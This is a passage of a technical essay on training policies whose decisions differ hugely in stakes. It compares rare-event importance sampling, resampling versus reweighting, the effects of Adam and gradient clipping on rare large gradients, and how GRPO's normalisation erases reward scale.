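The policy has to encounter the case first, though. In the six-range example, it would take about 111,000 episodes on average to reach its first decision above $1,000.

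A large reward is also an unreliable sign of high stakes, because a policy that chooses badly never receives it. If the wrong option pays nothing, a failed $10,000 decision looks the same as a failed one-cent decision. Suppose the policy gets one kind of $10,000 decision right one time in ten, so each is worth $1,000 on average. The training process replaces each success with 1,000 new attempts at the same case and divides their rewards by 1,000. Each replaced case then contributes $1,000 on average, which is correct. But only a tenth of the cases are replaced, and the rest contribute nothing, so the average across all cases is $100 instead of $1,000. Decisions that the policy gets right less often are underweighted more.

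This bias shrinks if the same decision recurs, since one success is enough to mark it as high-stakes from then on. It disappears if the process selects cases by their stakes instead of by the reward the policy received. Sometimes the stakes are explicit, like the amount on an invoice. When they aren't, the overseer who scores the actions could compare two of them and estimate the difference in value. Christiano's essay recommends such comparisons for another reason, which is that people judge differences more reliably than absolute values.

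Collecting 33 top-range decisions still means checking about 3.7 million situations, most of them with small stakes. A program can easily read that many invoices, but people can't estimate the stakes of that many decisions by hand.

Repeating a stored case can also mislead the policy if the outcome was lucky. Suppose an option pays $10,000 once in 10,000 tries and otherwise nothing, so it is worth $1 on average. If the process stores one win and repeats it 1,000 times, the policy will learn to take a bad bet. Nearly all new attempts at the same case would pay nothing, which would show that the win was luck. Shah's suggestion therefore works best with a simulator that can restart a case. A simulator can also be used to produce high-stakes cases on purpose.

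### When engineers know the rare event and its rate

The problem is easiest when engineers already know what the rare event is and how often it happens. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a network link breaking or a gust of wind rolling a robot over. The method requires a simulator in which engineers can change the event's rate, but it doesn't require knowledge of how the rest of the simulator works.

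In their model, the next situation s′ comes from a mixture of two distributions:

p(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′ | s, a) + ε g(s′ | s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the agent's action, and ε is the true probability of the rare event. The distribution f describes ordinary steps, and g describes what follows the rare event. The simulator replaces ε with a different rate, ε̂, and leaves f and g unchanged. Because f and g lead to separate sets of situations, they cancel out of the importance weight, which is ε/ε̂ after a rare event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after an ordinary step.

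To choose ε̂, the method splits the value of the current situation into a part T that comes through the rare event and a part U that comes through ordinary steps:

T = ε × E[r + γV(s′) | rare event]

U = (1 − ε) × E[r + γV(s′) | ordinary step]

best rate = T / (T + U)

V(s′) is the value of the next situation, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. If each episode is a single decision, γ is zero and the formula makes the probability of sampling each kind of case proportional to its frequency times its reward. This is the best proposal distribution when all cases of the same kind have the same outcome.

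The method doesn't know T and U at the start, so it estimates them as it goes. It begins with ε̂ at one half and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action with the policy, and use ε̂ to decide whether the rare event happens.
2. Simulate the next situation and observe the reward.
3. Multiply r + γV(s′) by the importance weight, and move the value estimate for s toward the result.
4. Update the running estimate of T if the event happened, or of U if it didn't.
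5. Set ε̂ to |T| / (|T| + |U|), but never below a small number δ or above 1 − δ.

Because the method starts at one half, it samples rare events immediately instead of waiting for the first one. The limits in the last step keep both kinds of case in the sample even if an early estimate is badly wrong.

Frank and colleagues first tested this on random processes with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 and an average reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. With these values and the paper's discount factor of 0.7, the formula gives a best probability for the rare event of about 0.27, or 270 times its natural probability.

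They compared the method with TD(λ), a standard way of estimating values, which sampled the rare event at its natural rate. They gave TD(λ) 2,300 steps for every step of their own method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once. TD(λ) still produced worse estimates across 70 runs. Their method did almost as well as an earlier algorithm that requires knowing and controlling every transition probability in the simulator.

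The second test used a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple policy built nine links in a tree, so any broken link cut the network in two and led to heavy penalties for undelivered traffic. Rewards ranged from about −10 million to 100,000. Frank and colleagues give the daily chance of at least one failure as 0.00896, but their stated rate of one failure per link every 1,460 days implies about 0.0061.

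The method raised the daily rate to 0.155, so each link failed about once every 54 days. Relative to 0.00896, this oversamples failures by a factor of about 17 and gives a weight of about 0.06 to a day with a failure and 1.17 to an ordinary day. The method's value estimate settled quickly, while TD(λ)'s estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. Speed matters because each episode simulated ten years of traffic.

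### From measuring a policy to improving it

Both tests evaluated a fixed policy. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to learning a policy. Its agent decides which server should run a user's program as the user moves around, and whether to keep a backup on another server. A backup uses resources at every step but helps only when a server fails.

Suppose a server fails with probability 0.001 per step, each failure costs $10,000, and a backup costs $5 per step. The backup is worth having because it saves $10 per step on average. But 1,000 steps at the natural failure rate have a 37% chance of including no failures, and the agent would then learn that backups waste money. If the simulator makes the server fail half the time and the engineer forgets to reweight the failures, the agent will pay up to $5,000 per step for the same backup. With the correct weight of 0.001/0.5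 = 0.002, each failure counts as $20 and happens half the time, so the average loss is again $10 per step.

Siew and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning, the family of algorithms that includes DQN, converges to the best policy for the natural failure rate. In simulations driven by recorded data, it also reduced the losses from failures considerably compared with ordinary Q-learning. With nine servers, the problem has 32,400 combinations of situation and action, so they estimate T and U for each situation rather than for each combination. This simplification assumes that the agent's actions don't affect failures. If an agent could make a server fail by overloading it, a single adjustable failure rate would not describe the problem.

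### Learning which conditions to simulate

An engineer may know that strong winds can crash a helicopter but not which winds matter most for choosing a policy, or how often to simulate them. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) learns both during training. Its simulator can set *environment variables*, such as wind speed or friction, that the finished agent can't control. The algorithm learns the parameters ψ that determine how the simulator draws these variables, together with the policy's parameters θ.

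After each episode, the algorithm makes two updates. The first, which improves the policy, multiplies the episode's policy gradient, g, by the importance weight w = p/q_ψ, where q_ψ is the proposal distribution that ψ defines. The algorithm then divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's second derivative, which measures how sharply the gradient changes.

Both the gradient and the second derivative grow in proportion to the rewards, so the scale cancels when the gradient is divided by the second derivative. A parameter that matters only during rare events with huge penalties therefore gets a step of ordinary size. In effect, each parameter has its own learning rate, but this can't separate high-stakes decisions from low-stakes ones when both depend on the same parameter.

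The second update changes ψ to make the first one less noisy. The noise in the weighted gradient is

E[w²|g|²] − |E[wg]|²

with both averages taken over episodes from q_ψ. The second term is the squared length of the true gradient, which doesn't depend on ψ. Differentiating the first term shows that the noise falls fastest if ψ moves in the direction

E[w²|g|² × ∇ log q_ψ]

This has the same form as a policy gradient, with w²|g|² in place of the advantage. Conditions that produce a large weighted update therefore become more likely without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

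Ciosek and Whiteson tested the algorithm on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of natural episodes, they shifted the landscape sideways, which changed when the car should reverse, and multiplied the penalties by 1,000. If the two kinds of episode are otherwise alike, the rare ones account for about 91% of the total penalty, so sampling by frequency times stakes would make them about 91% of training episodes.

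In the first version of the task, the policy had separate parameters for normal and rare episodes, and the algorithm learned to draw rare ones about 80% of the time. In the second, the policy used the same parameters for both, and the learned rate was about 90%. The weights then bring the penalties much closer together:

| Rate of rare episodes | Normal penalty after weighting | Rare penalty after weighting | Ratio |
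|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (natural) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 4.95 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

With separate parameters, an ordinary policy gradient got better at normal episodes but barely improved overall, because it trained on so few rare ones. OFFER learned normal episodes more slowly but did far better overall. It also succeeded in a harder version, where the rare event required two triggers at once and two other variables made the ground slippery or the car jittery. On a simulated robot arm that occasionally worked near a wall, OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the ordinary policy gradient failed to solve the task.

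OFFER has to encounter a rare event before it can learn that the event matters. If it starts from natural sampling, an event with a probability of 0.01 takes about 100 episodes to appear, while a top-range decision in the six-range example takes 111,000. Until then, nothing makes OFFER sample the conditions that produce the event more often, and the second update could even make them rarer. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that a poor proposal distribution only slows convergence, provided that it can produce every possible episode and the gradient estimates aren't too extreme. But that guarantee is little help if the important case comes up once in ten million episodes.

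### Does practice at one scale help at another?

Christiano hoped that practice on smaller decisions would help with larger ones. The version of mountain car with shared parameters offers some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. Only about a tenth of OFFER's training episodes were normal, compared with 99% for the ordinary policy gradient. OFFER was worse at normal episodes at first but soon caught up. According to Ciosek and Whiteson, this happened because the two kinds of episode are similar enough for practice on rare ones to help with normal ones.

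It is harder to tell whether training on low-stakes episodes helped with high-stakes ones. The ordinary policy gradient trained almost entirely on normal episodes and did much worse overall. Little of that training may have transferred, or the policy may have been damaged by the occasional rare episode, which could move the shared parameters up to 1,000 times as far as a normal one. A clearer test would train a policy on normal episodes alone and then evaluate it on the shifted landscape.

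Shared parameters also have a drawback. The policy in this version couldn't observe which kind of episode it was in, so it had to use one strategy for both. Without the weights, it would choose the wrong strategy, as in the earlier choice between a cautious rule and a bold one.

In the version of their algorithm for large problems, Frank and colleagues give rare and normal situations separate features. When situations share features, the algorithm has to multiply the weights from every step of an episode, which can make the estimates very noisy. Separate features remove the need for this product, but what the algorithm learns about one kind of situation then no longer carries over directly to the other.

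### Using surprise as a guide

An agent without an adjustable simulator can look for important cases among its own errors. The closest widely used method to Shah's suggestion is *prioritised experience replay*, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues introduced in 2015. Agents such as DQN store past steps in a memory and learn from them repeatedly. DQN draws these steps with equal probability, while prioritised replay draws step i with probability

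P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α, where p_i = |δ_i| + a small constant

Here δ_i is the gap between the network's value estimate and its target, a measure of surprise. The exponent α sets how strongly surprise affects the choice, and α = 0 brings back equal probabilities. To correct for the uneven sampling, the algorithm multiplies each update by

w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored steps. With β = 1, this is the full importance weight. The algorithm starts with a lower β and raises it to 1 during training, and it divides all the weights by the largest one so that they only ever shrink an update.

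Common settings are α = 0.6 and an initial β of 0.4. With these, the algorithm replays an error of $10,000 about 4,000 times as often as an error of one cent. The full correction reduces the ratio between the weighted errors from a million to about 250. Early in training, when β is 0.4, the correction is incomplete, and the large error has about 145 times as much influence relative to the small one as it should.

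Prioritised replay beat equal sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games. Those agents trained on clipped rewards, though, so the results are weak evidence about how it handles decisions with very different stakes.

Surprise is a sensible guide for reducing noise, because the size of the error largely determines the length of the gradient. But a case's surprise can differ greatly from its stakes. Suppose the network correctly predicts that the wrong option in a $10,000 decision pays nothing, and the policy keeps choosing it. The error is zero every time, even though a better choice would be worth $10,000. A coin toss for $100 produces a large error every time, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

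Stored errors also go out of date. The algorithm recalculates a step's error only when it replays that step, so a step whose error was once small may not be replayed for a long time. New steps get the highest priority to ensure the algorithm replays them, but it can't replay a decision that has never come up.

### Predicting which conditions lead to failure

A model can sometimes steer a simulator toward failures that are still uncommon in the data. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as a second player that tries to make the agent fail. Their model estimates v(s), the probability of failure starting from situation s, and draws the next situation from

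q(s′) = p(s′) × v(s′) / v(s)

For example, suppose a car meets a driver running a red light at 0.1% of junctions and then has a 10% chance of crashing. At the other junctions, the chance of a crash is one in 100,000. Junctions with a red-light runner therefore contribute 0.0001 to the overall crash probability, and the others contribute about 0.00001, so the simulator should include a red-light runner about 91% of the time. The importance weights keep the estimated crash rate correct.

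In a small grid world with moving lava, the trained agent failed about 0.4% of the time. This method needed 552 episodes to reach a stable estimate, while ordinary sampling needed 19,306. Its episodes were longer, so the proportional saving in simulated steps was smaller (8,884 compared with 78,300). For harder problems, Xu and colleagues replace the table of values with a statistical model that predicts v for situations the simulator hasn't visited.

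The model still needs some failures to learn from, and a well-designed system may produce almost none. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) have the model learn from near misses at first. Their algorithm counts the worst episodes, a fixed share of the total, as failures, even if nothing went wrong in them. It changes the proposal distribution to produce more episodes like those, then raises the threshold for failure and repeats until it reaches real failures.

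The same idea could help find high-stakes decisions. In the six-range example, each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves about a tenth of the decisions, so five rounds would lead from ordinary decisions to those above $1,000. This would work only if the features that distinguish a $10 decision from a $1 decision also help distinguish a $1,000 decision from a $100 one. Those features might not reveal a rare legal clause that turns a routine contract into a $10,000 liability.

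A search can also converge on one kind of failure and miss the others. In Corso and colleagues' example of a controller that balances a pendulum, an earlier method found only one type of failure, while theirs approximates the whole distribution of failures. They train several proposal distributions and combine them, so that different ones can cover different failures.

ARC hopes to make estimates from a network's internal workings. These estimates would need no examples of failure, but they wouldn't by themselves provide cases to train on.

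### Finding dangerous moments in driving

Self-driving cars are the most developed application of these ideas, since crashes are rare. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a car's safety on the road would take hundreds of billions of miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around a car to create dangerous situations more often (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023).

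According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the method removes long stretches of driving in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that require a response, such as another driver running a red light. The network that controls the surrounding traffic then learns only from those moments.

Feng and colleagues found that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times more efficient. A test that would otherwise take 100 billion miles would then take between 1 million and 100 million miles. They also tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic.

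However, the method trained the traffic, not the car. A car trained in this traffic without importance weights might learn to expect someone to run a red light at every junction and drive far too cautiously. Removing uneventful moments is harmless when estimating crash rates because they contribute nothing to the rate, but in the six-range example, removing every decision below $1 would discard a third of the value.

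### When the prediction is wrong

With correct weights, a wrong prediction of stakes adds noise, sometimes a lot, but no bias. In the six-range example, suppose a model underestimates the value of the top range by a factor of 100 but gets the other ranges right. The process then draws a top-range decision only once in 500 episodes, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the total to within 10% rises from about 100 to about 2,800.

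Overestimating the top range to be safe is as bad as underestimating it. An overestimate by a factor of 100 also raises the number to about 2,800, because top-range decisions then take up 95% of the episodes and leave only 5% for the other five ranges, which hold five sixths of the value.

Overestimates of the stakes are easier to correct than underestimates. If the model overestimates the stakes of some decisions, the process keeps drawing them, and their actual rewards soon reveal the error. If it underestimates the stakes, the process rarely draws those decisions, so the policy gets little practice on them and the process collects little evidence that could change the prediction.

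A defensive mixture would hardly help with an underestimated top range, because natural sampling produces so few of those decisions. Setting a minimum share of episodes for each range works better. If the top range gets at least 5% of the episodes, the number needed falls from about 2,800 to about 160. Frank and colleagues' lower limit δ does the same for a known rare event. But a minimum share only works if top-range decisions can be identified as a group, even if their value is unknown. If a $10,000 decision can't be distinguished from a one-cent decision until the outcome arrives, no sampling rule can make it more likely to be chosen than the one-cent decision.

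## Is drawing a case more often the same as weighting it more?

Drawing a case 1,000 times as often changes the expected gradient in the same way as multiplying its reward by 1,000. Importance sampling relies on this identity. A high-stakes decision that appears at its natural frequency with a $10,000 reward is weighted, and Christiano's proposal oversamples it instead. The change matters only because training takes noisy steps rather than following the expected gradient exactly, and widely used optimisers treat one huge gradient differently from many ordinary ones.

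### One large step or a thousand small ones

At a learning rate of 0.04, one $10,000 decision moves the toy policy's parameter θ by 100 and locks in its choice. With 1,000 decisions worth $10 each instead, the first moves θ by only 0.1. The average step is 0.4 × u(1 − u), where u is the chance of choosing well, so the steps shrink as the policy improves. After all 1,000, θ is about 6 and u is about 99.7%. The policy still tries the other option roughly once in 400 attempts, so it can still discover a mistake.

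Weighting a case more also makes the gradient estimate noisier than drawing it more often does. If a case with gradient g makes up a share f of the draws and has weight w, it adds fwg to the average gradient and fw²g² to the mean square. One draw with a weight of 1,000 therefore adds as much to the average as 1,000 draws with a weight of 1, but 1,000 times as much to the mean square.

### How weighting can make training unstable

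*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that this noise can change where training ends. Its toy example has one parameter, θ, and training tries to reduce a loss that has low points at θ = −1 and θ = 1. In the population, 40% of cases pull θ toward −1, but only when θ is negative. The other 60% pull it toward 1, but only when θ is positive. The best value is 1 because more of the cases pull θ there.

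However, the larger group supplies only 10% of the data. Weighting corrects this by multiplying that group's gradient by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while resampling draws the group 60% of the time.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and θ is already close to 1. Under resampling, each draw from the larger group halves the distance to 1. Under weighting, the step is six times as long, so θ lands on the far side of 1 at twice the distance. Draws from the other group do nothing here. On average, each step multiplies the squared distance by

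resampling: 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55

weighting: 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

The error shrinks under resampling, but under weighting it grows until θ crosses zero. Near −1, the weight is only 0.4/0.9, and the same calculation gives a factor of 0.64, so θ settles there. In a simulation by An and colleagues, a weighted run that started at 1.1 ended at −1.

Their stability condition for the weighted case simplifies to η × w ≤ 2. With a weight of 6, the learning rate can be at most a third, and with a weight of 1,000, at most 0.002. Resampling is stable at learning rates up to 2, however imbalanced the data are.

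A lower learning rate prevents this kind of instability but doesn't equalise the noise. In a second toy case, with V-shaped low points and the same proportions, the variance of the weighted gradient is about 180 times as large near the right answer as near the wrong one. Random steps therefore move θ away from the right answer far more easily than from the wrong one. Under resampling, the noise is about equal in both places.

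An and colleagues found the same ordering on real data. They trained a network to predict which bank clients would open a deposit account, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, resampling scored 0.952, weighting 0.931 and no correction 0.928, averaged over ten runs. In a reinforcement learning test, they estimated the values of a policy that moves left or right around a ring of 32 positions, using data from a policy that moved in one direction more often than the other. Weighted estimates got worse as that imbalance grew, while resampled ones hardly changed. Both methods used the same learning rate in that test, and weighting might have done better with a lower one.

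### What Adam does to a rare large gradient

That analysis assumes plain gradient descent, but many engineers use Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter. One tracks the gradient g and the other its square:

m_new = 0.9m + 0.1g

v_new = 0.999v + 0.001g²

step = η × m_new / √v_new

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives 0.9 and 0.999 as the usual settings for Adam's β₁ and β₂. The running root-mean-square of the gradient is written √v.

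Suppose every gradient is 1 until a single gradient of 1,000 arrives. Then

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,001

and √v rises from 1 to about 32. The first average spreads the 1,000 over the following steps, as 100, 90, 81 and so on, but Adam divides each part by about 32. In total, the rare case moves the parameter as far as about 32 ordinary steps, when it should count for 1,000.

Ordinary steps shrink as well, to about 1/32 of their usual size. Because v loses only 0.1% of its excess per update, they take about 5,800 updates to return to half their usual size and 8,400 to reach 90%. During the recovery, the parameter moves less than it normally would, by the equivalent of roughly 5,600 full-size ordinary steps.

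The shrinking affects every gradient, so the rare case loses influence relative to the others only if v has time to recover before the next one. If a gradient of 1,000 arrives at regular intervals among gradients of 1, its influence compared with all the ordinary gradients combined is:

| Updates between rare cases | Correct ratio | Ratio under Adam | Share of its influence that the rare case keeps |
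|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.77 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 3% |

This can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose one update in every 900 has a gradient 1,000 times as large as each of the others and opposite in direction. Its pull should exceed the combined pull of the other 899 by 1,000 to 899, but under Adam it is smaller, by about 24 to 28.

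Reddi and colleagues prove that Adam can fail in this way for any fixed settings in the usual range. In their simplest example, a gradient of size C points the right way on every third step, and gradients of size 1 point the wrong way on the other two. With C = 10, every three steps contribute 10 in the right direction and 2 in the wrong one, so the right direction should prevail. Adam instead ends at the worst available point, although this example uses a β₂ of about 0.01, which makes v depend almost entirely on the latest gradient.

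Their remedy, AMSGrad, bases its divisor on the largest v so far, so the divisor never shrinks after a rare case. This keeps the rare case's relative influence but would permanently leave ordinary steps at 1/32 of their size unless the engineer raised the learning rate. Another remedy is to give v a longer memory by raising β₂. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves that ordinary Adam converges if β₂ is large enough for the problem and can diverge if it is too small.

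Engineers who want stable training have a reason to lower β₂ instead. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that lowering it from 0.999 made sudden jumps in the loss rarer in a language model with 187 million parameters. With β₂ at 0.95, ordinary steps would recover to half their size within about 190 updates, but the rare case would count for only about six ordinary steps.

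*AdaShift* (2018) attributes the discount to the way a large gradient also raises the v that divides it. Without that link, the gradient of 1,000 would pass through at nearly full size and bring back the original problem of one enormous step.

### Gradient clipping discounts even more

*Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit to that limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 1, a gradient of 1,000 becomes 1, and the rare case counts for one ordinary step. If Adam then uses the clipped gradient, v doesn't change, so ordinary steps keep their usual size.

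The same gradient of 1,000 therefore has very different effects under each method:

| Method | Ordinary steps that the rare case is worth | Later ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1,000, all at once | Unchanged |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | About 32 | Below half size for about 5,800 updates |
| Clipping at 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 1,000 draws with the gradient divided by 1,000 | 1,000, one at a time | Unchanged |

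In the last row, every gradient is 1, so √v stays at 1 and clipping never takes effect. Without such sampling, both Adam and clipping reduce the influence of rare high-stakes cases, and an engineer who looked only at the rewards wouldn't notice.

Large batches reduce the discount under Adam. If 100 episodes share a batch and the ordinary gradients agree, one rare case raises the batch's average gradient only to about 11 and √v only to about 1.06. Clipping at 1 would still cut that batch's whole gradient to about an eleventh, including the part from ordinary cases.

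Discarding large gradients can be right when they are disturbances. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size while training language models to predict text. Setting them to zero improved a 60-million-parameter model. The paper's optimiser, also called SPAM, shrinks these gradients instead and regularly resets Adam's running averages. But no text in that training was worth more than any other, so the result doesn't support discarding a large gradient from a $10,000 decision.

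### When weights change the best policy

All of this concerns the path that training takes. Whether weights also change the best policy depends on whether decisions compete with one another.

Let r(x, y) be the expected reward of action y in situation x, and let w(x) be any positive weight. The weighted total for a policy that takes action y(x) in each situation is

Σ p(x) w(x) r(x, y(x))

If the policy can choose each y(x) separately, the sum is largest when each term is largest. Multiplying r(x, y) by the positive number p(x)w(x) doesn't change which action makes it largest, so the best policy is the same for every set of positive weights.

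The same argument works for a limited policy, such as a small network, if one of the policies it can represent does at least as well as all the others in every situation. The converse also holds. If one policy is optimal for every set of positive weights, it remains optimal when nearly all the weight is on any one situation, so no other available policy can do better in that situation. Weights can therefore change the optimum exactly when no available policy is best in every situation.

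The earlier choice between a cautious rule and a bold one is such a case. The cautious rule earns $500 more on the small decisions and the bold rule earns $400 more on the large one, so multiplying the large decision's reward by anything above 1.25 makes the bold rule optimal. A policy that could tell the two kinds of decision apart would use each rule where it worked best, whatever the weights. OFFER's shared-parameter policy was limited in the same way as the choice between the two rules.

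Decisions also share training time. Even if each has its own parameters, their weights determine which ones the policy learns first, and a run that stops early leaves the others not fully learned.

### Weights that fade during long training

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so they rarely have to fit one worse to fit another better. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still mattered in that case. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained for 1,000 passes over the images and repeated each setting with nine random starts.

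Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the two, whether the images showed cats and dogs or other things. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. The 82% figure uses a majority vote over the nine starts, which removes some randomness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

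The effect also faded with Adam and in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. Engineers usually train that model for three or four passes through the data, but predictions under the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

The explanation lies in the loss. Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, which for a confident correct answer is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the right answer's score leads. A weight w then has the same effect as a fixed change in the margin:

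w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 shifts the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once the network has fitted every example, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, so a fixed shift matters less and less.

Byrd and Lipton found several exceptions. Weighting kept its effect when they stopped training early. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the margins, preserved part of the effect, but how much depends on the size of the penalty, which people don't usually choose with stakes in mind. Some effect also survived in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, though they couldn't establish why. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve the effect.

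Removing some of the images of one animal did change the final predictions, and weights didn't correct for the imbalance. This shows that the mix of training cases can matter when weights don't, but it doesn't show that repeating a case would help. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) points out that giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to including that many copies of it, and that copies don't move the final boundary either. The effect of drawing one logged $10,000 decision 18,500 times may therefore fade as the effect of a weight does, while 18,500 different decisions from a simulator give the network new examples to fit.

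Later work mostly confirms the finding and identifies a more specific cause. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, provide a theory for it. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute it to the exponential in the loss rather than the size of the network. Their alternative loss falls as a power of the margin, so a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it, and the weight's effect doesn't fade. With weights, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) finds that weights have a stronger effect when the loss falls more slowly.

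Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show how weights affect training before their effect fades. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and ten of each of the other two. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, training reaches the same solution with or without weights.

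These experiments used classification with fixed labels, where every example has a right answer that the network can memorise. Reinforcement learning resembles them only if the policy can do well on every case and trains long enough to do so. If training ends too soon, the policy lacks capacity, or doing better on some cases means doing worse on others, the weighting still matters.

### Sampling and weighting in language-model training

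Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Upsample or Upweight?* by training translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. When they drew the Romanian pairs more often, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 0.62, compared with 2.25 when they weighted those pairs more. Drawing them more often also made training faster, but both methods eventually reached the same loss on new text.

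When French replaced Czech, heavy oversampling also made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore oversample at first and later return to natural frequencies. In a test with more languages, this did as well as constant oversampling on languages with little data and better on languages with plenty. With unequal stakes, however, returning to natural frequencies would also require returning to full-size rewards, and Adam and clipping would again reduce their effect on training.

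In reinforcement learning, sampling a problem more often can also turn up a success that the policy hasn't yet found, which weighting can't do. When every attempt at a problem fails, the advantages are all zero, and multiplying them by a weight leaves them at zero. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving harder problems more attempts. Its objective emphasizes a problem with success rate u by a factor of 1/u, of which 1/√u comes from extra attempts and 1/√u from a weight. A problem with a 1% success rate then gets about seven times as many attempts as one with a 50% rate, instead of the 50 times as many it would get if all the emphasis came from attempts.

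This learned up to twice as fast as GRPO, a common method that gives every problem the same number of attempts and normalises rewards within each group. Xiong and colleagues also changed the objective to the average logarithm of the success rate to favour hard problems, so the gain doesn't come from sampling alone.

The clearest evidence for weighting comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on data containing seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics, without changing the data, raised the score on a school mathematics test from 27.7% to 38.6% and on a general knowledge test from 31.4% to 32.3%. Changing the proportions of the data, rather than the weights, improved mathematics but worsened general knowledge.

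They argue that each subject needs its own amount of data and its own learning rate, and that changing the proportions can't set both. In a simplified model where the subjects share no parameters, they prove that no mixture with a single learning rate can match separately tuned rates on both subjects. An automatic version of their method, which gives less weight to subjects with a higher loss, raised scores on five tests by an average of 7.8 points in their longest run. Most comparisons rest on one run per setting.

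This result is compatible with the argument for resampling, because the weights were small and mathematics made up an eighth of the data. A subject with doubled weight contributes only twice as much to the mean square of the gradient as it would with doubled data. At a weight of 1,000, the factor is 1,000, and the rare case may not appear for thousands of updates. Li, Zhang and colleagues also searched for the weights that gave the best test scores, while importance sampling must keep frequency times weight fixed to preserve the total reward.

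## What language-model training now does to stakes

Adam and gradient clipping reduce the influence of a rare, very large reward, but much current language-model training removes information about stakes before either is applied. It does so through one division in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and many developers have since adopted or modified.

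### How GRPO scores an answer

PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the policy usually does in a situation. GRPO does without that network. It has the model write a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the advantage of answer i as

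A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one prompt is worth $1 and another $10,000. The model writes four answers to each, and two of the four succeed:

| | $1 prompt | $10,000 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10,000, 10,000, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5,000 |
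| Advantages | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The advantages are identical, so the two prompts have the same weight in training. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the formula equally and changes nothing. (Some versions use G − 1 instead of G when computing σ. The advantages are then about 0.87 instead of 1, but still the same for both prompts.)

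The division loses no information about stakes if every correct answer earns 1, as in most training on mathematics. It also keeps updates at a steady size, which is useful with a single learning rate.

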